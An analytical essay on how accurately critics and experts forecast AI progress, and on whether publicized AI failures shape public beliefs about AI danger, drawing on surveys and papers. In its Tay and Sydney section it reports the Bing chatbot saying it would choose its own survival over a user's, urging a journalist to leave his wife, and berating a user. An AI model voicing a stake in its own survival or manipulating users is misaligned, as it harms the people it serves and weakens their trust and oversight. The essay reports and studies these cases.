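In 2022, Marcus wrote that he would be very surprised if GPT-4 did not share the "fundamental lack of reliability" of earlier models. He had long warned that language models make things up. Both predictions held up well. Less than a year later, ChatGPT invented court cases that lawyers cited in *Mata v. Avianca*, and in February 2026 Google's AI Overviews still got 9% of factual test questions wrong.

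These predictions were more useful than Marcus's forecast that he and Davis could break GPT-4, because a company deciding whether to let a chatbot answer customers needs to know if it will keep inventing facts. But the predictions don't confirm Marcus's explanation, since a patchy model of the world would also make a system unreliable.

Critics were also more accurate than AI companies on some forecasts. In March 2025, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress* calls this "definitively false" and puts the actual share at about 40% of all code and 20% to 25% of code in finished products. It attributes the gap partly to the time people take to adopt new tools. A forecaster who underestimates what models can do can therefore still overestimate how soon people will use them.

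### Forecasts of mathematics

Arguments between bloggers are a poor sample of expert opinion, because people who expect to lose don't usually bet. Forecasting tournaments are better, since everyone answers the same questions. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) describes a 2022 tournament in which 169 people made forecasts over four months. According to the Forecasting Research Institute (2025), which ran the tournament, they were 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people with excellent records of prediction.

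One question was whether AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the experts gave this a probability of 8.6% and the superforecasters 2.3%. AI systems reached that level in July 2025.

An event with a probability of 2.3% happens about once in 43 times, so this result alone can't show that the superforecasters were badly calibrated. It does favor the experts' forecast over theirs, by a likelihood ratio of about 3.7 (8.6 ÷ 2.3).

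The institute now regularly surveys a large panel of experts. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a few famous mathematics problems that each carry a $1 million prize. AI solved one in about October 2026. If the chance were the same in each of the 15 years, a 60% chance overall would mean only about 6% in the first year. Most experts probably expected the chance to grow over time, which would make the first-year chance even lower.

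Forecasts about software have gone out of date quickly too. In April and May 2026, the panel predicted the longest programming task AI could complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert would need. The median expert forecast was 3.4 hours. The best result was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, but a new model reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

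*Hurtling through 2026* (2026), from the blog Planned Obsolescence, scores ten predictions its author made in January. The forecast for software tasks already looked too conservative by early March. Another prediction was that AI couldn't get a paper into a top mathematics journal. The author later decided that AI had proved this wrong too, but on a closer look found the case more ambiguous.

### Did failures cause the misses?

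Most of these forecasts were too low, and forecasters made them when publicized AI failures were plentiful. These surveys don't show whether the failures caused the low forecasts, because none recorded which failures the forecasters had seen or showed failures to only some forecasters, chosen at random.

Vitor's forecast is the clearest case of one shaped by a failure, because he gave DALL-E 2's errors as his reason for it. Marcus used GPT-2's errors to argue for different approaches, but he had doubted since the 1990s that neural networks could reason. His forecast may have led him to look for the errors, rather than the errors leading him to the forecast. Alexander saw the same errors and predicted that they would soon be gone.

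Matthew Barnett, another losing bettor, gave a different explanation. He and Tamay Besiroglu bet that no more than one of a list of AI milestones would be reached by the end of 2025. In a comment on Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, Barnett wrote that he expected to lose. He said he had overestimated how long AI would take and hadn't noticed that it would reach the milestones in time if past trends continued. He didn't mention any AI failures. People don't always know why they believed something, but his explanation would also account for many of the other misses.

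The experts in the tournament had presumably seen more AI failures than the superforecasters had, yet they gave the Olympiad result a higher probability. If failures were the main cause of low forecasts, one might expect the opposite. But the experts had also seen more successes, so this is only weak evidence against that explanation.

Publicized AI failures probably contributed to some low forecasts, mainly by making people think that a weakness was permanent. The evidence is too limited to say how much.

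### Vivid successes and dull measurements

Successes can shift forecasts just as much. In November 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel said that AI would probably match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier that year, he would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) calls AI's advances in mathematics a "really important update".

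The essay lists what people said about AI and mathematics each year. In 2023 they complained that a model couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, and in 2024 that it could barely solve any problems from a high school competition. AI won Olympiad gold in 2025, and in 2026 it solved a Millennium Prize Problem in 88 hours. Patel had once asked Amodei why language models, which know so much, couldn't connect ideas from different fields to make discoveries, and by 2026 they were doing this in mathematics.

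An AI's solution to a Millennium Prize Problem would be as easy to share as an AI answer recommending glue on pizza. Publicized successes are also a selected sample, because companies rarely announce the theorems their models fail to prove. But an extraordinary success is better evidence of ability than an absurd error is of inability. A capable system that answers enough questions will eventually make an absurd error, but an incapable one can't produce a correct proof of a famous conjecture by chance, however many times it tries.

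AI's success in mathematics is weaker evidence about other kinds of work. Patel quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that AI research doesn't depend much on either, and mostly requires people to try many combinations of known ideas and measure which ones work, which AI already does well in mathematics. The forecast depends heavily on AI research resembling mathematics in this way.

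*Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes many people also reconsidering their forecasts in response to less exciting evidence. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, had just reported that Anthropic was making progress on well-defined tasks twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed most of the speedup to the company's use of AI. The report and the theorem came out at about the same time, so it's hard to say which did more to change people's minds.

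Expert panels have changed their forecasts much less. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that artificial general intelligence would arrive before 2100 and, if it did, expected it in 2050, while superforecasters expected it in 2047. Over nine months, experts had raised their average estimate of AI's impact by 2040 from 7.86 to 8.06, on a scale where 8 is a technology like electricity and 9 is one like agriculture.

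The gap between 2050 and Patel's 2030 exists partly because the panel answered in April and May, months before AI solved the Millennium Prize Problem. The panel's standard was also demanding. AI would have to outperform professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor, and most of the panel would have to agree that it had. But forecasters still disagree after recent events. In a debate that Patel hosted in late November, Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Daniel Kokotajlo put it above 50%.

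The research group Epoch AI has tested whether AI models that can solve hard problems can also do a job. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of its own employees on any task drawn from its work. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. This counts somewhat against Patel's comparison between mathematics and AI research, although Epoch's work differs from that of AI companies.

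"None met the standard" sounds much worse than the average scores, which were 82% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 65% for GPT-6.2 Astra. A month earlier, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) had reported 65% for the leading models. If Epoch graded both rounds the same way, the top score rose 17 points, but still no model met the standard.

Epoch's Anson Ho had run a smaller version of this test on his own job, and AI failed every task. He forecast that this would change by the end of the decade.

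## Beliefs about the dangers of AI

People have drawn opposite conclusions about the dangers of AI from similar failures. Some think that a system that recommends walking to a car wash can't take anyone's job, let alone escape human control. Others think such systems are already dangerous because companies and governments use them anyway. A third group worries more about strange behavior than foolish behavior, and sees a chatbot that threatens its users as a sign that developers can't control what they build.

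### Too foolish to be dangerous

The car wash joke about jobs is a popular version of the argument that AI is too foolish to be dangerous, but experts have made similar ones. In 2015, Andrew Ng compared worrying about powerful AI to worrying about "overpopulation on mars", which Bowman cites as an example of complacency.

In *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) called the fear that people will lose control of a highly intelligent system "extremely premature". They argued that anyone who fears AI will work too well has to assume both that it works and that developers can get it to carry out any goal they clearly state.

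But many people who fear losing control assume that developers can't do this. Bowman, for example, describes the risk that developers choose a safe goal but training produces a system that pursues a slightly different one. Such a system would have to be capable, but not necessarily obedient. Raji and colleagues were also writing before ChatGPT came out. AI has since solved a Millennium Prize Problem, so it clearly works for some difficult tasks, even if it still makes absurd errors.

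### Dangerous because it doesn't work

Raji and colleagues were mostly concerned with harm that faulty systems had already done. Michigan's MIDAS program falsely flagged over 20,000 cases of unemployment benefit fraud. One of the people it accused, Brian Russell, had to file for bankruptcy, and the state took two years to clear him. The tenant-screening company RealPage gave Davone Jackson a false arrest record, which kept him out of low-income housing. He spent nearly a year in a small motel room with his nine-year-old daughter.

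The researchers started with a database of over 800 reported incidents and controversies. They kept 283 from 2012 to 2021 in which the technology had reportedly failed and caused harm, and used them to develop categories of failure. Some systems were built for impossible tasks, such as judging from people's faces whether they are criminals. Others had design flaws, broke down in conditions their developers hadn't planned for, or couldn't do what the seller claimed.

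In one case, the British government canceled students' visas because voice recognition software suggested that someone else had taken their English tests. The testing company classified 58% of 58,459 tests as invalid. Experts' estimates of the software's error rate ranged from 1% to 30%. If those rates apply to the tests marked invalid, between about 340 and 10,000 of the accusations were false. Even a 1% error rate, which would be excellent for a chatbot, could have led to hundreds of people wrongly losing their visas.

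Raji and colleagues selected these cases because something had gone wrong, so the cases can't show how often such systems fail. They do show that institutions deploy faulty systems and act on the results, which is enough to support the argument. But few of the failures were vivid. A false arrest record looks just like a true one, so a landlord who sees it has no reason to suspect an error. Many systems that public agencies call intelligent use simple hand-written rules, so their failures are poor evidence about chatbots.

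### Tay and Sydney

On March 23, 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot that was supposed to talk like a young American and learn from its conversations. Users soon began teaching it abusive language. Some of its worst posts came from a function that repeated whatever a user typed, but others didn't. When someone asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay replied that Gervais had learned totalitarianism from Hitler, "the inventor of atheism". Microsoft withdrew Tay after about 16 hours and more than 90,000 posts, and blamed a coordinated attack.

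Many headlines described Tay as a bot that Twitter users had corrupted. Later that year, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy included Tay in a list of AI failures and predicted that such failures would become more frequent and more serious.

In February 2023, Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine, Bing. The chatbot sometimes called itself Sydney, its internal code name. One user asked when a new *Avatar* film was showing, and the chatbot insisted that the year was still 2022 and asked the user to apologize. It also told a student who had published its confidential instructions that it would probably choose its own survival over his. Kevin Roose, a columnist at the New York Times, talked to it for two hours. It told him that it loved him and urged him to leave his wife.

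The Times published the whole transcript. Roose wrote that he no longer thought factual errors were the biggest problem with these systems. He now worried that they would learn to persuade people to do harmful things. The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger collected examples of the chatbot's behavior in a post titled *Bing Chat is blatantly, aggressively misaligned*. A misaligned system's aims or behavior differ from what its developers intended.

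This argument holds whether or not the chatbot meant anything it wrote. Microsoft obviously didn't want its search engine to tell a journalist to leave his wife, so the behavior is good evidence that the company's methods for shaping the chatbot were weak. It is much weaker evidence that the chatbot had aims of its own. Roose had asked the chatbot about its "shadow self", the psychologist Carl Jung's term for the part of a person that they hide. He also acknowledged that the chatbot might have been imitating science fiction about an AI that seduces a human. But the person who asked about *Avatar* only wanted to see a film, so leading questions can't explain all of the hostility.

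Microsoft soon limited conversations to five questions each, which made such exchanges much rarer. So the company could restrict the chatbot even though it hadn't managed to correct it. The decision to release it was also partly to blame, since a user had complained about a rude test version on Microsoft's support forum the previous November.

Sydney is also evidence that a system can behave this strangely without being too foolish to be dangerous. It ran on an early version of GPT-4, and a month later GPT-4 answered all 15 of Marcus's old prompts correctly.

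Strange AI behavior can have an ordinary explanation. Bowman gives the example of a 2017 headline in which the Huffington Post announced that Facebook had shut down an AI robot after it created its own language. Facebook's researchers had been training programs to negotiate with each other and hadn't rewarded them for sticking to English. The researchers changed the training because they wanted programs that could negotiate with people.

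### What the danger depends on

People who disagree about these cases are often talking about different dangers. The danger a system poses can depend on its abilities, its reliability, its aims and how people use it.

An absurd answer is direct evidence about an AI system's reliability, but unreliability doesn't reduce every danger. A pharmacist has to be right nearly every time, so frequent errors are a good reason to doubt that a chatbot will soon replace one. But someone who uses AI to break into computers can try again after each failure. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, 300 independent attempts have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Errors can also cause harm directly, as they did in MIDAS.

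A model's failure to count coffee mugs correctly is poor evidence about its other capabilities, as the results of Humanity's First Exam suggest. The same model may still be able to write convincing propaganda or find a flaw in a bank's software.

The glue answer is not evidence about the software's aims, since Google's software was only repeating a joke. Sydney's threats are somewhat relevant, but a chatbot's replies to a journalist who asks about its dark side are poor evidence of what it would do with access to someone's email. Researchers could learn more by repeatedly giving a system email access in a safe setting and recording what it does.

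People mostly decide whether an AI system is deployed. A wrong answer harms nobody if it stays in a laboratory, but Google released AI Overviews to users across the United States. An absurd answer that reaches the public suggests that a company's tests missed something, though even good testing will miss some errors in a product with so many users.

### Underclaiming and hype

Bowman argues that underclaiming makes it harder to prevent harm from current systems and to prepare for stronger ones.

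Suppose a company screens job applications with a program that is biased against women. Researchers might hope to discourage the company by saying that the program doesn't understand language. But if the company sees that the program picks applicants it likes, it has little reason to trust the researchers. It may then also ignore their correct warning about bias, especially because the applicants suffer the harm and the company gets the benefit.

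Bowman thinks researchers can't do the technical and political work that stronger systems require without a clear picture of what current systems can do. They also can't expect outsiders to act on warnings about rapid progress if they deny that there has been any. Bowman doesn't consider any of the arguments for catastrophe conclusive, but thinks even a small risk of global catastrophe calls for a dramatic response. If the fears are mistaken, accurate reporting would help show that too, and could free up money for other uses, since one foundation alone had spent over $200 million on such risks by the time Bowman wrote.

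Bowman acknowledges that hype is dangerous too, because it can encourage reckless deployment. Raji and colleagues add that critics can contribute to hype, and they borrow Lee Vinsel's term "criti-hype" for criticism that exaggerates a technology's power in order to warn about it. Such criticism also advertises the product. Many people feared, for example, that Cambridge Analytica could manipulate voters with personality profiles, but its product was barely better than chance at assigning the right personality scores.

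Neither paper measures how often the harm it warns about occurs. Bowman reports no case of a company ignoring a warning because researchers had underclaimed, and Raji and colleagues don't show that critics' exaggerations led anyone to buy a faulty product. Both concerns are plausible, but they apply best to different systems. Officials who use something like MIDAS are more likely to trust it too much, whereas people preparing for the most advanced models are more at risk of judging them by old failures.

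### What the public expects and fears

Surveys show little sign that jokes about AI errors have reassured people about their jobs. Anthropic (2026) surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans in late 2025 about 20 possible harms from AI, and job loss was the most common worry, at 64%. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 7 in 10 respondents thought that AI would cut jobs. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) quotes a truck driver in Minnesota who can "just see" self-driving trucks running up and down the interstate around the clock. Years of news about self-driving crashes evidently hadn't convinced him that his job was safe.

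In Anthropic's survey, 54% of people who used AI every day at work worried about losing jobs to it, compared with 70% of people who never used it. Anthropic suggests that regular users may have seen AI's limitations for themselves, or learned to use it in ways that make them feel more secure. People who already felt secure may also have been more willing to use it.

Fewer people worried about AI "going rogue" than about criminals, governments or terrorists misusing it. But *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that about 8 in 10 of the 2,140 American adults in a September 2026 AP-NORC poll said keeping AI under human control should be a very or extremely important priority for the government. Someone could say this without thinking that a loss of control is likely.

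In the same poll, 64% said that AI was developing too quickly. Earlier that month, a researcher who had just quit Anthropic warned that AI could end humanity, and *We're living in an AI twilight zone* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that the warning got 142 million views on X. The warning probably doesn't explain the poll result, because Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) had already put the figure at 63% in February. The polls aren't strictly comparable, though, because 16% of people told Pew that they weren't sure.

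VandeHei and Allen write that many people find AI "simultaneously underwhelming in daily use and terrifying in its trajectory". If so, people can laugh at a chatbot's mistakes and still fear future AI systems.

*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared 10,980 US adults with 1,334 Anthropic staff in August 2026 and found that the two groups largely agreed on what AI could already do. If publicized failures had badly distorted the public's view of current AI, the public would probably have rated it much lower than the people who build it did. The groups disagreed about the future, with only 39% of the public expecting AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 91% of staff. Over half of the staff, but 5% of US workers, expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then.

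This suggests that the public and the staff differ mainly over how fast AI will improve. Anthropic's staff see models before the public does, but they may expect too much because they chose to work at an AI company and benefit if it succeeds. The public may have expected too little in the past, since a slight majority told Quinnipiac that AI was developing faster than they had expected. Publicized failures could be one reason for those low expectations, but the poll doesn't show why people had them.

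### Experiments on perceived risk

Some studies have tested whether reading or hearing about AI's risks changes people's minds. Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, randomly assigned 500 people to see either a generic disclaimer or a series of cards about the risks of language models. The cards lowered trust in chatbots for health information by 0.45 standard deviations. In a random pair with one person from each group, the person who saw the cards would trust chatbots less about 62% of the time. On average, the cards didn't make people more confident about when to rely on a chatbot.

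However, the cards described kinds of risk, not news about a particular failure. People who read them also rated how important each risk was before they answered the questions about trust, and the rating task may have hinted at what the researchers expected.

*What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2026) used realistic failure scenarios, many based on reported incidents. In one, a chatbot recommends euthanasia for a dog with diarrhea. The 960 participants were widely aware of failures that appear in a chatbot's answers, such as made-up facts, but often didn't know about problems that arise earlier, such as in how developers collect data. This is consistent with people learning about AI's dangers from its visible errors, but they could also learn about those errors by using chatbots themselves.

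Arguments can have a large effect on beliefs about the dangers of AI even without a publicized failure. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a talk at Harvard on whether AI threatens human existence. The audience's median estimate of the risk from unimpeded development rose from 50% to 70%, and people who knew less beforehand tended to change their estimates more. But people who attend such a talk may be unusually open to its message, and the study had no comparison group.

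In an experiment by Manoli and colleagues, one AI's sabotage made people think worse of AIs in general. The experiment comes closer to testing the effect of a case like Sydney, but it measured moral opinions rather than expectations of harm.

None of these studies showed people a vivid failure and then measured how dangerous they thought AI was, so the claim that publicized failures have distorted beliefs about danger rests mainly on inference. To test it, researchers could randomly assign people to read about the glue answer, Sydney, MIDAS or something unrelated to AI, and then ask them separately about job loss, harm from errors and loss of control. They would also need to check how the effects vary between readers, because the same story could reassure some and frighten others, and these effects could cancel out in the average.
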